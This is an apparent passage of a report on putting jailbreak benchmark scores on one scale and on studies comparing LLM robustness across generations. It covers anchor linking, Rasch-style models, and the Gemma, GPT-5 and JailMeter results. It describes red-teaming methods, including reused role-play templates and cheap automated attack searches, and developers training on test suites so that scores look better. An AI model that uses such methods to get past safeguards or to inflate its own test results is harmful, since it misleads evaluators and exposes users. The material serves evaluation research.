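Repeated searches also reduce the effect of luck. If the searches are independent and the rate is constant, ten breaks of each system narrow the 95% interval for the ratio to a factor of about 2.5 either way, compared with 39 for one break of each. For a system that takes seven hours to break, ten breaks take about 70 hours of expert time.

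## How can scores from different attack suites be put on one scale?

Having the same people attack both systems controls for many differences, but it takes many hours of expert time. If two attack suites share some attacks or have been run on some of the same models, testers can also use the overlapping results to estimate statistically how much stronger one suite is than the other, then convert scores between them. Exam boards and price statisticians have used this approach for decades.

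### Two kinds of anchor

Exam boards write new questions for each sitting, and some papers are easier than others. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes several ways to adjust for this, two of which suit AI models. In one, the same candidates take both papers. In the other, different candidates take each paper, but everyone also answers a shared set of questions, called the anchor. If the second group does better on the anchor, it is stronger, and the examiners allow for that when they compare the papers. The SAT, a US university admissions test, used an anchor as early as 1941.

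For robustness tests, the first method means running old models on the new suite, and the second means keeping some old attacks in it. The first is hard to arrange with human test-takers, who get tired and learn from one test to the next. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that it suits models much better, because every model can take every part of a test. Only the second method is possible when the old models are no longer available.

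Moses also lists requirements for treating converted scores as interchangeable. For example, the two tests should measure the same thing under the same conditions, and candidates should have no reason to prefer one version, but a developer that has trained its model on the old suite has a reason to prefer that suite.

Price statisticians face a similar problem because products keep changing. A fixed-base index follows one basket of goods for years, while a chained index updates the basket regularly and multiplies the short-term price changes together. According to Klick's *Measurement of Chain Drift in the Chained CPI-U*, the fixed basket can become less representative, and the chained index can drift away from the fixed one. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found only small amounts of drift in its own chained index for 1999 to 2017, according to *Chain drift in the Chained Consumer Price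 Index*. The analogy with attack suites is limited because developers train on the attacks that testers publish, while shops don't cut a product's price because it is in the basket.

### Attack strength minus robustness

To convert scores, a tester needs a rule for how a stronger attack changes them. Adding or subtracting percentage points doesn't work, because it can produce rates below 0% or above 100%. The simplest workable rule uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

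ln(p / (1 − p)) = s − r

Here p is the probability that an attack succeeds, s is the attack's strength and r is the model's robustness. If s equals r, the attack succeeds half the time. Only the difference between s and r affects p, so the tester can set one model's robustness to zero and measure everything else from there. In education this is the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, with a candidate's ability in place of strength and a question's difficulty in place of robustness.

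In the earlier example, the old model had an ASR of 40% on last year's suite and 70% on this year's, and its successor had 45% on this year's. The rule can predict the successor's missing ASR on last year's suite.

| | Last year's suite | This year's suite | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% (−0.41) | 70% (0.85) | 1.25 |
| Successor | predicted 19% (−1.45) | 45% (−0.20) | 1.25 |

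The old model's scores imply that the new attacks are stronger by 1.25 in log-odds. Subtracting 1.25 from the successor's −0.20 gives −1.45, which corresponds to an ASR of about 19%.

If each of the three scores is based on 100 independent goals, the 95% interval for the prediction is about 10% to 32%. The calculation also assumes that all attacks in a suite are equally strong. Suppose last year's 40% was an average of 70% on half of the attacks and 10% on the rest. Applying the same gain in robustness to each half separately gives 45% and 4%, so the prediction rises to about 24%. Testers therefore get a better prediction from individual attack results than from averages.

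### When the successor beats its prediction

Suppose someone runs the successor on last year's suite and gets 5%. Even allowing for the uncertainty in the prediction, chance would rarely produce a score this low, though 10% would not have been surprising. The old attacks have become less effective against this model in particular, as would happen if its developer had trained on them.

The old attacks then no longer work as an anchor. If the old model had been withdrawn, testers could run only the successor on both suites. From its scores of 5% on the old suite and 45% on the new one, they would estimate that the new attacks are stronger by 2.74. Adding 2.74 to the old model's −0.41 would give it an estimated ASR of 91% on the new suite, when the true figure is 70%. The successor would then appear to have cut the ASR from 91% to 45%, which is nearly twice the real improvement.

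A low score can have causes other than the developer training on the suite. The developer may have fixed the weakness that the old attacks depend on for other reasons, or the judge may incorrectly score the new model's style of refusal. If another recent model, from a developer known not to have used the suite, also scores far below what was predicted for it, training on the suite is a less likely explanation.

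### Screening the anchor attack by attack

Often only part of an anchor is bad. Moses recommends checking whether individual anchor questions behave differently for different groups, and testers can do the same with attacks. In this invented example, the anchor has four kinds of attack:

| Kind of attack | Old model | Successor | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 60% | 35% | −1.02 |
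| Translation | 40% | 19% | −1.04 |
| Multi-turn | 30% | 13% | −1.05 |
| Template | 50% | 2% | −3.89 |

If the rule holds, all four changes should be about equal. Three of them are, but the change for the template attacks is clearly different. The average change is −1.75 with the template attacks and −1.04 without them. The tester would remove the template attacks from the anchor but still report them.

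This method finds attacks that differ from the majority, but the majority may be the unsound ones. If the developer had trained on three of the four kinds, the fourth would stand out, and the tester would remove the only sound part of the anchor. To avoid this, testers need evidence from outside the anchor, such as results on attacks they have kept secret. They should also set the rule for removal in advance, or they could keep removing attacks until they got the result they wanted.

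Screening shortens the anchor as well. Moses gives a long-standing recommendation that the anchor contain at least 20 questions or 20% of the test, and advises that it resemble the whole test. A suite can easily contain 20 prompts, but if they all use the same two techniques, one round of training could make them all unsuitable as anchors.

Testers can also look for models with an unlikely pattern of results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) did this with data from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. A model that resists hard prompts but fails on easy ones gets a poor "person-fit" score, as might a student who had seen some of the answers. To test the method, the team told models to be as cautious as possible, either on one kind of harm or whenever a certain phrase appeared. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the method detected 90% of the models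 that were cautious on one kind of harm and 97% of those that were cautious when the phrase appeared. It detected only 35% when models were cautious on every prompt.

Training on part of a suite might leave the same kind of uneven pattern, though the team didn't test that. Training on the whole suite would be harder to detect.

### Do attacks have a fixed strength?

The log-odds rule assumes that one number can describe a model's robustness, and that an attack is equally strong against every model. If both were true, the most robust model would do best against every attack. But in tests by He and colleagues, which of two attacks was stronger depended on the model. After 100 calls, tree search was 1.55 log-odds stronger than repeated sampling against GPT-4o, but 2.13 weaker against the more robust of the two gpt-oss models.

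The difficulty of the goals is more consistent across models. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) ranked harmful requests by how many attempts each one took, and the rankings for different models typically correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. Some requests are harder to jailbreak on most models, but models still differ considerably.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained only 47% of the variation between models across their eight benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. This rules out one scale for safety as a whole. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A single scale for jailbreaks is still possible, because most of the benchmarks used no jailbreaks and they also covered truthfulness and refusals of harmless requests.

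One of the three factors may partly reflect the scoring method. It combines AdvBench with a benchmark of health questions, the only two of the eight benchmarks that score replies by text matching.

The team also rejected the simplest model on all eight benchmarks, because some prompts separate robust models from weak ones much more sharply than others do. A common remedy is to multiply s − r by a separate slope for each prompt. Differences in slope could also explain the successor's 5% without any training on the suite. If the old attacks were about 2.4 times as sensitive to robustness as the new ones, the successor's improvement on the new suite would predict a fall from 40% to 5% on the old one. Testers can't estimate a slope from one old model, so they should run several before they conclude that a developer trained on the suite.

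Slopes take a lot of data to estimate. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their 192 models into two halves, the HarmBench prompts with the steepest slopes in one half kept only 38% of that steepness in the other. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 76%. Few robustness tests have close to that many models, so a simpler rule may be more reliable even though it fits less well.

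### How errors build up over several versions

A benchmark that changes every year needs a chain of links, each connecting one version to the next. Each link adds error. If these errors are independent, the total error grows with the square root of the number of links.

The table shows how quickly this happens. It assumes 100 goals per suite and scores like the old model's 40% and 70%. It also assumes that the difference in strength between two suites varies from model to model with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, which is small compared with the reversal He and colleagues found. Each cell gives the 95% range around a converted score of 50%, counting only linking error.

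| Links in the chain | One anchor model per link | Eight anchor models per link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% to 76% | 40% to 60% |
| 4 | 9% to 91% | 31% to 69% |
| 9 | 3% to 97% | 23% to 77% |

With one anchor model, a converted score means little after a single link and almost nothing after four. Eight anchor models make a short chain usable, but they don't help if the errors all go in the same direction. That will happen if developers train on each old suite and testers then use it as the anchor. Every link will exaggerate how much stronger the new attacks are, so the chain will show steady progress even if there is none.

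Testers can shorten the chain by linking each new version to several earlier ones. Moses reports that from 1994 to 2016 each new SAT form was linked to four old ones, which made a faulty link easier to spot and less damaging. Robustness testers could also compare the first and third versions of a suite directly. If that direct link differs from the sum of the first-to-second and second-to-third links by more than chance would explain, at least one of the three links is wrong.

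The choice of anchor models matters as well as their number. The conversion between SAT and ACT scores differed for men and women, largely because mathematics counted for half of the SAT score and a quarter of the ACT score. A link estimated on small open models might likewise be wrong for large ones. In the MLCommons benchmark, attacks made the three small models much less safe but on average had almost no effect on the five large ones.

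*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines how scores relate across two versions of a test from METR, a research organisation. The test measures the length of task that AI systems can complete, and seven systems had results on both versions. A system that scored twice as high as another on the old version scored about 2.3 times as high on the new one. The new version was therefore not simply easier or harder, which would have changed all scores by about the same factor. Costa calculates that testers would need 23 to 31 shared systems to reliably detect a distortion of 10%, although fewer might be enough if they were chosen to cover a wide range of scores.

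### What Epoch AI did for capabilities

Researchers have rarely linked robustness scores in this way. The best-known example of linking AI benchmarks concerns capabilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The project came from the research group Epoch AI, with co-authors at Google DeepMind, and used this formula:

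score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ converts log-odds into a percentage. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs have scores. The method still works because enough models have scores on several benchmarks, which connects even models with no benchmark in common. To get this overlap, Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

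A single number would probably predict robustness scores less well than capability scores, because developers choose which harms and attacks to defend against. Capabilities tend to rise together, so one number predicts many capability scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it explained 71% of the variation on average. Even so, some developers' models did better than predicted at coding and worse at tasks with images.

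A mathematics problem also stays about as hard unless its answer leaks, whereas an attack can lose most of its strength against one developer's models after a patch. Robust models often score 0%, which has no finite log-odds.

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, come closest to putting scores from different jailbreak suites on one scale. One of their four scales measures how well models refuse harmful requests. They combined 875 requests with 397 jailbreak techniques and tried each prompt 40 times on nine reference models. They kept the prompts that at least one model resisted between 20% and 80% of the time, and used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each was to resist. These estimates stay fixed, so a tester can place a new model on the scale without retesting the old models.

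If the new model is too robust for the existing prompts, an automated search looks for harder ones that the model resists about half the time. The nine reference models are then tested on the new prompts, which places those prompts on the old scale. This may stop working as models improve. A prompt that defeats a very robust model half the time may defeat all nine reference models nearly every time, so the tester would know only that the prompt is stronger than anything the nine can resist. The tester would have to replace the reference models gradually, with some overlap each time. Scores would also lose their meaning for the models of any developer that trained on the fixed prompts.

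*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) takes a related approach, predicting an AI attacker's success from the gap between its score and the target's on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. This helps forecast how stronger attackers will do. But MMLU-Pro doesn't measure safeguards, so the gap would stay the same if a developer made a model safer without making it more capable.

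### What testers would have to keep

Linking scores depends on having old models that still work as they did. Companies often withdraw hosted models before the next suite exists, so someone has to arrange access in advance. Costa recommends running a fixed panel of open-weight models on every version of the suite, since anyone can keep copies of them. Such a panel can't represent commercial systems with filters around them. Developers of those systems would have to preserve the old model with its safeguards and let testers use it.

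A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) links capability scores from 2024 to 2026. It assumes that each version's ability is constant, so it treats a name that points to updated files as a new version. Before using an old hosted model as an anchor, a tester can send it some of the original prompts and compare the replies with the stored ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried something similar on 16 hosted models with 500 prompts each. Their method identified 13 of the 14 distinct models it was meant to recognise.

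Ho and colleagues had to use average scores because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should. For a robustness test, this means publishing the result for every combination of model, attack and goal. People running a secret suite could replace the text with code numbers, so that outsiders could check the anchor without seeing any prompts.

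Stanford AIMS Lab's *h4rm3l* dataset has some data of this kind, with individual verdicts for six models, 113 attacks and 50 AdvBench goals. That is enough to study whether attacks keep the same order of strength from model to model, but six models, the newest from 2024, are too few to link suites over time.

Attacks that work on only one family of models have no general strength to estimate, even with better records. An attack that succeeds 80% of the time against one developer's models and never against anyone else's would distort the scale wherever a tester placed it. Testers should leave it out of the anchor but still report its results separately, because people who use those models are exposed to it.

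## What do studies across model generations show?

Few testers have kept the data needed to convert scores between suites, so most evidence on whether newer models are more robust comes from studies that test models of different ages with the same procedure. Six such studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026), *Strata-Sword* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2025) and *JailMeter* report that newer models are safer. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who built the PandaGuard testing framework, found no consistent improvement. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) and *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) found that some newer models did worse than their predecessors.

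| | Models | Attacks | Judge | Reported trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakao and Takemoto | 72, from January 2024 to April 2026 | None | GPT-5.4 | Newer models safer |
| *JailMeter* | 12 Llama and GPT models | 11 methods, 60 goals | A small model fine-tuned for the job | Newer models safer |
| Zhao and colleagues | 23 from several developers | 14 methods plus the plain goals, in English and Chinese | QwQ-32B | Newer models safer |
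| Shen and colleagues | 49 from many developers | 19 methods, 100 goals | Three language models and a phrase-matching rule | No consistent change |
| Ford and colleagues | Two from each of four developers | 726 prompts written by people | 29 people | Two developers worse, two better |
| Mitra | Four generations of Google's Gemma | A new automated search for each model | Llama 3.1 8B | Worse, then better |

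Four of the six studies test resistance to known attacks, because the testers gave every model prompts they had prepared in advance. Mitra's study provides some evidence about resistance to a capable attacker, though its attacker was a fairly simple program. Nakao and Takemoto's study measures neither kind of resistance, because it involved no attacks. None of the six studies measures real-world harm.

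### A trend found without any attacks

Nakao and Takemoto put each model in control of a simulated robot in a patient's room and gave it 270 harmful instructions in plain words, such as an order to ignore an emergency alarm. GPT-5.4 judged whether the model's reply and planned actions broke any of the American Medical Association's ethical principles. On average, the models broke at least one principle in response to 54.4% of the instructions. Newer models tended to have lower violation rates. The rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61, where −1 would mean that every model did better than all the older ones.

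This is a trend in how often models refuse undisguised requests, which is equivalent to the rate without attack in the MLCommons benchmark. A model that refused every plain request but complied with every jailbreak would get a perfect score. Nakao and Takemoto leave jailbreaks to future work.

The mix of models also makes the trend look stronger than it is. Release date accounts for about 37% of the variation in rankings across the whole panel, but only 16% among the 26 proprietary models (correlation −0.40) and 21% among the 46 open-weight models (correlation −0.46). The overall figure is higher because the proprietary models were newer on the whole and much safer, with a median violation rate of 23.7% against 72.8% for the open-weight models.

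Part of the trend remains after controlling for model size. Nakao and Takemoto fitted a regression to 45 open-weight models and found that, among models of the same size, a release date one standard deviation later was associated with a violation rate 13 points lower. The models are not fully independent, since 14 of the 72 are medical versions of general-purpose models. Still, this is good evidence that newer open-weight models refuse plainly harmful instructions more often.

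Across the 72 models, Nakao and Takemoto found no relation between the violation rate and the rate of refusing harmless instructions, so low violation rates did not come simply from refusing everything. But within the Claude and Gemini families, the models with fewer violations refused more harmless instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third of them.

### When the attacks are older than the models

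*JailMeter* did use jailbreaks, but its procedure favoured the newer models. All 11 attack methods date from 2023 or 2024. When a method needed a model to develop its prompts on, the team used Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o mini, partly to save money, and then sent the finished prompts to all 12 models. Any model much newer than those two therefore faced attacks developed on an older model, and its developer had had time to train against them.

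This design would likely produce a falling ASR even if all 12 models were equally robust to attacks built for them. In Google's tests of Gemini, replaying old injections suggested a far bigger improvement than rerunning the attacks did. The falling ASR supports only the narrower claim that newer Llama and GPT models are better at resisting this set of old prompts. The size of that improvement is hard to judge because the paper shows the results only as a heatmap.

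The judge could also have affected the trend. It was trained on replies from the same two older models, and the team checked it on 330 replies, all from GPT-4o mini. It agreed with people on 95% of those, but nobody has reported its accuracy on replies from newer models.

Zhao and colleagues offer some evidence on how an attack's age affects its success. One of their simpler attacks used a template that did not appear in common public collections, and it worked much better than most attacks of similar complexity. They think it worked because it was new, which is plausible, but the template may just have been a good one. To isolate the effect of age, a tester would need old and new attacks that had been equally strong when they first appeared.

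Old attacks can remain effective. Of the 19 methods that Shen and colleagues tested, the second most successful was a role-play template shared online since 2023, with an average ASR of 15% across 49 models. In the study by Ford and colleagues, the testers wrote all the prompts before the newer models came out, yet the ASR rose for two of the four developers. Older attacks tend to favour newer models in a comparison, but they don't guarantee that newer models will score better.

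### Models too weak to jailbreak

A different problem can make older models look more robust than they are. *JailMeter* found that smaller models sometimes had lower attack success rates than larger ones because they could not follow complex jailbreaks. They gave confused or irrelevant replies, which the judge correctly marked as failed attacks. Older models also tend to be less capable, so the same thing can happen when comparing generations.

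Suppose two models are equally willing to help with a harmful request once they understand it, and comply 40% of the time. The older one can decode 30% of the disguised requests in a suite, and the newer one can decode 90%. If understanding and willingness are independent, their ASRs will be

0.30 × 0.40 = 12%

0.90 × 0.40 = 36%

The attack success rate has tripled, although the newer model is no more inclined to do harm. The increase reflects greater exposure to attack, but it doesn't show whether the model's safety training got worse.

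How much a model's incompetence raises its robustness score depends on the judge. *JailMeter* requires a complete answer to the original request, and Shen and colleagues count a success only if a judge gives the reply 10 out of 10. Both rules make weak models look more robust, because an incompetent answer counts as a failed attack. A judge that counts any clear attempt, as HarmBench's does, reduces this effect but cannot remove it, because a model that has not understood the request will not attempt it.

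The age of the attacks and the weakness of older models therefore bias the scores in opposite directions, and the net effect depends on the attack suite. Simple old templates will tend to show robustness improving, while complicated attacks that only recent models can follow will tend to show it declining.

### One developer at a time

Zhao and colleagues say that safety shows a clear "temporal trend", citing the worse results of early open models such as Vicuna and Mistral compared with later ones such as Llama 3, STAIR and Oyster. But these models come from different developers with different priorities. Researchers made STAIR and Oyster by retraining other models specifically for safety, and Oyster comes from the same Alibaba group as the benchmark.

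If one arranges some of the other models by date, the trend disappears.

| | Release | ASR, English | ASR, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 13.7% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 version | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Mistral Large | November 2024 | 45.8% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | April 2025 | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5-chat | August 2025 | 17.2% | 14.7% |

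The newest OpenAI model has the highest ASR of the three in both languages. On the most complex English attacks, the ASR was 35% for GPT-4o, 9% for o1-preview and 48.5% for GPT-5-chat. Chance does not easily explain the 13.5-point difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat, since the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points with 200 prompts per model. The ASR for o1-preview may be low because it reasons at length before it answers, which GPT-5-chat does not do. If so, the comparison mixes differences in model type with differences in release date.

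Results also depend on the language of the test. Llama 3.1 8B did much better than Qwen3 32B in English and much worse in Chinese. A tester who treated the two as successive generations of open model would conclude that robustness had declined in English and improved in Chinese.

Shen and colleagues tested more models than any of the other jailbreak studies. They used the same helper model, Llama 3.1 8B, for every attack that needed one, so that the choice of helper would not cause differences between attacks. They found that safety "does not consistently improve over time" and that the newer models differed from each other more than the older ones did. Without added defences, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o had attack success rates below 3%, while the later DeepSeek-R1 had a rate above 20%.

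They also report that some Qwen3 models did worse than Qwen2.5 models. Both generations come from one developer, but differences in size can still distort the comparison. The Qwen models they tested range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and larger models of the same generation tended to be safer. Comparing a small Qwen3 with a large Qwen2.5 would make the newer generation look worse because of size alone, much as the number of small models in the MLCommons panel affected its overall gap. Only pairs of about the same size can show whether the generation itself made a difference.

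The judges in this study would have disagreed on the absolute figures in any case. Agreement between the phrase-matching rule and the three language models was only 0.07 to 0.13 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Results for the successive commercial models discussed earlier are also mixed. Opus 5 resisted injections better than Opus 4.8, while Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.4 improved on their predecessors in only some tests.

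### Did GPT-5 get worse or better?

Ford and colleagues used the same prompts to compare pairs of models from four developers. Twenty-six experienced testers wrote 363 pairs of prompts, each with a text-only version and a version with an image. People then rated how harmful each reply was, from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"), without knowing which model had written it. Ford and colleagues report that the attack success rate rose from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5.

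Their attack success rates closely match the share of replies rated 2 or higher, so a reply with only "minor, negligible" harm seems to count as a successful attack. Readers can use the published ratings to try stricter definitions of success.

| Older → newer model | At least mildly harmful | At least moderately harmful | Very or extremely harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19.2% → 26.6% | 15.2% → 12.7% | 9.4% → 5.5% |
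| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 10.7% → 19.1% | 5.7% → 8.2% | 3.2% → 4.4% |
| Pixtral 12B → Large | 62.4% → 54.9% | 53.4% → 43.4% | 37.6% → 29.2% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Omni | 38.6% → 33.9% | 30.9% → 26.9% | 20.5% → 18.2% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o when mildly harmful replies are counted, but better when they are excluded. For the most harmful replies, it had the largest proportional improvement of the four pairs. The newer Claude model did worse than its predecessor by all three definitions of harm, though it stayed near the bottom of the range. The other two developers' newer models did better by all three definitions, but Pixtral Large is also much bigger than its predecessor.

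A change in how GPT models decline requests probably explains much of the reversal. Raters recorded a flat refusal in 62.8% of ratings for GPT-4o but only 0.4% for GPT-5. GPT-5 mostly gave answers that raters considered harmless, but a longer answer gives raters more to object to than a one-line refusal. When raters disagreed, they were most often choosing between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", and that choice determines whether the attack counts as a success.

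The raters are another source of doubt. Seventeen people rated the older models and 12 rated the newer ones, and the analysis lists 29 participants, so apparently nobody rated both. Ford and colleagues adjust for how strict each rater was, but without shared raters or shared replies, no adjustment can separate the effect of a stricter group from that of more harmful models. If the second group had also rated some of the stored replies from the first phase, the study could have compared the two groups' strictness directly.

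Stricter raters alone would have raised the rates for all four developers, but the rates fell for two of them. The comparison between developers is therefore more reliable than the size of any one change. On mild harm, GPT and Claude worsened relative to the other two developers' models.

The type of prompt matters too. The ASR for text-only prompts fell from 30% for GPT-4o to 26% for GPT-5, while the ASR for prompts with images rose from 9% to 27%. A text-only benchmark would have reported a slight improvement. (The paper's main text gives lower ASRs for GPT-4o than its table of results does, but the individual ratings support the table.)

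### A new search for each Gemma model

Mitra avoided the problem of old attacks by searching for new ones against each of four generations of Gemma, which date from 2024 to 2026 and grow from 7 to 31 billion parameters. An automated search looked for the best attack of each of about 250 kinds. Each kind combines a strategy, a text encoding and a type of harm. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of kinds for which the search ended with a successful attack. Mitra ran the search three times per model and also replayed the attacks found for each model on the other three.

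| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goals, no attack | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| New search for each model | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Attacks found for other generations | 4.7–7.9% | 7.9% or less | 4.5–6.7% | 1.4–2.8% |

Gemma 3 did worst and Gemma 4 did best. All three searches against Gemma 3 gave a higher ASR than any search against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But three runs per model are too few to show a conventionally significant difference between two models. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, and two of them put the three highest ASRs in the same group, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. The first version of the paper reported p-values near 0.03, which Mitra later traced to a software error.

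The results on the plain goals add to the evidence that Gemma 3 was more compliant than Gemma 2. Mitra sent the same 400 to every model, and Gemma 2 complied with 5.2% of them while Gemma 3 complied with 11.3%. That difference is larger than the margin of error of about four points, so it is probably real, at least according to this judge.

Mitra suggests that adding the ability to read images may have disrupted Gemma 3's safety training. Gemma 4 also reads images and did best, so that ability cannot fully explain Gemma 3's result. Other possible causes are a change in the training data or method, or a larger model being better able to follow complicated attacks.

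The averages also combine very different changes across types of harm. For cybercrime, the ASR fell from 70% for Gemma 1 to 2% for Gemma 4. For misinformation, it rose from 7% to 53%, although results from the three searches against Gemma 4 varied widely. A suite covering only one of these subjects would have shown either near-total success in resisting attacks or a serious decline.

The 400 plain goals are themselves a static test and showed the same rise and fall, so Mitra goes too far in concluding that static benchmarks would have missed it entirely. A fixed set of attacks might well have missed it, though. If a tester had built a suite of attacks against Gemma 1 and reused it for each new release, the ASR would have started at 21.3%, dropped below 8% for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and ended below 3% for Gemma 4. These results would have looked like rapid progress, with no sign that Gemma 3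 was the easiest of the four to break with new attacks.

### Why few attacks carried over

The low transfer rates do not by themselves show that Google fixed old weaknesses, because the attacks transferred just as badly in the other direction. Attacks found for later generations succeeded only 4.7% to 7.9% of the time on Gemma 1, which nobody had trained to resist them. On Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the replayed attacks succeeded less often than plain goals, although the two sets contained different mixes of harms.

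More likely, the search selected attacks that suited one particular model. Each search could try up to 10,000 prompts and kept the highest-scoring ones, so it found prompts that exploited peculiarities of its target that the next generation doesn't share. Jain and colleagues saw the same specificity when they replayed successful attacks against other developers' models.

The search also favored prompts whose replies the judge wrongly labeled harmful. When a larger model rechecked 46 of the replies that the judge had labeled harmful, it gave only 34 of them the same label. If a prompt was selected because of such an error, there is no reason to expect it to work on another model.

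The low transfer gives users some protection from people who reuse old prompts. It does little to stop someone willing to search again, because each run took only about four hours on two graphics processors. An attacker needs only one successful attack, and even against Gemma 4, an ASR of 12.3% means that a typical run found about 30 different kinds.

### Refusals that look like safety

The first version of Mitra's paper counted an attack as successful whenever the model did not refuse. The second version also requires the reply to be harmful, which changes the results considerably.

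| | Did not refuse | Gave a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1, new search | 59.4% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 2, new search | 45.5% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 3, new search | 68.7% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 4, new search | 33.9% | 12.3% |
| Other generations' attacks on Gemma 3 | 44–46% | 4.5–6.7% |

The looser rule inflates the success rate by a factor of two to three for new attacks and six to 16 for replayed attacks. Both rules put the four generations in the same order, but they lead to different conclusions about transfer. Nearly half of the attacks found for other generations still worked on Gemma 3 under the looser rule, which would suggest that old weaknesses persist, but almost all of those attacks had stopped doing harm under the stricter rule.

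The same choice of rule would distort a comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5 far more. GPT-5 hardly ever refuses outright, so a judge that checks only for refusals would give it an ASR close to 100% on the prompts that Ford and colleagues used, although raters found nearly three-quarters of its replies harmless. As developers replace flat refusals with partial or redirected answers, scores based on detecting refusals will show a decline in safety that may not have happened.

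### What a successful attack is worth

Even an accurately measured fall in the ASR does not necessarily mean less danger, because newer models can do more for an attacker who succeeds. AISI reports that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. It first saw models write laboratory protocols detailed enough to be feasible in late 2024.

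Suppose the ASR for cyber requests halves from 40% to 20% over the same period, while the share of tasks that a jailbroken model can complete rises from 10% to 50%. If the two are independent, the chance that an attacker gets working help changes from

0.40 × 0.10 = 4%

to

0.20 × 0.50 = 10%

With these invented attack success rates, the newer model is twice as hard to jailbreak but two and a half times as likely to give an attacker what they need. Although real attackers differ in what they need, none of the six studies could detect such a change. *JailMeter* comes closest because its judge checks whether the answer is complete, but it does not check whether the answer would work.
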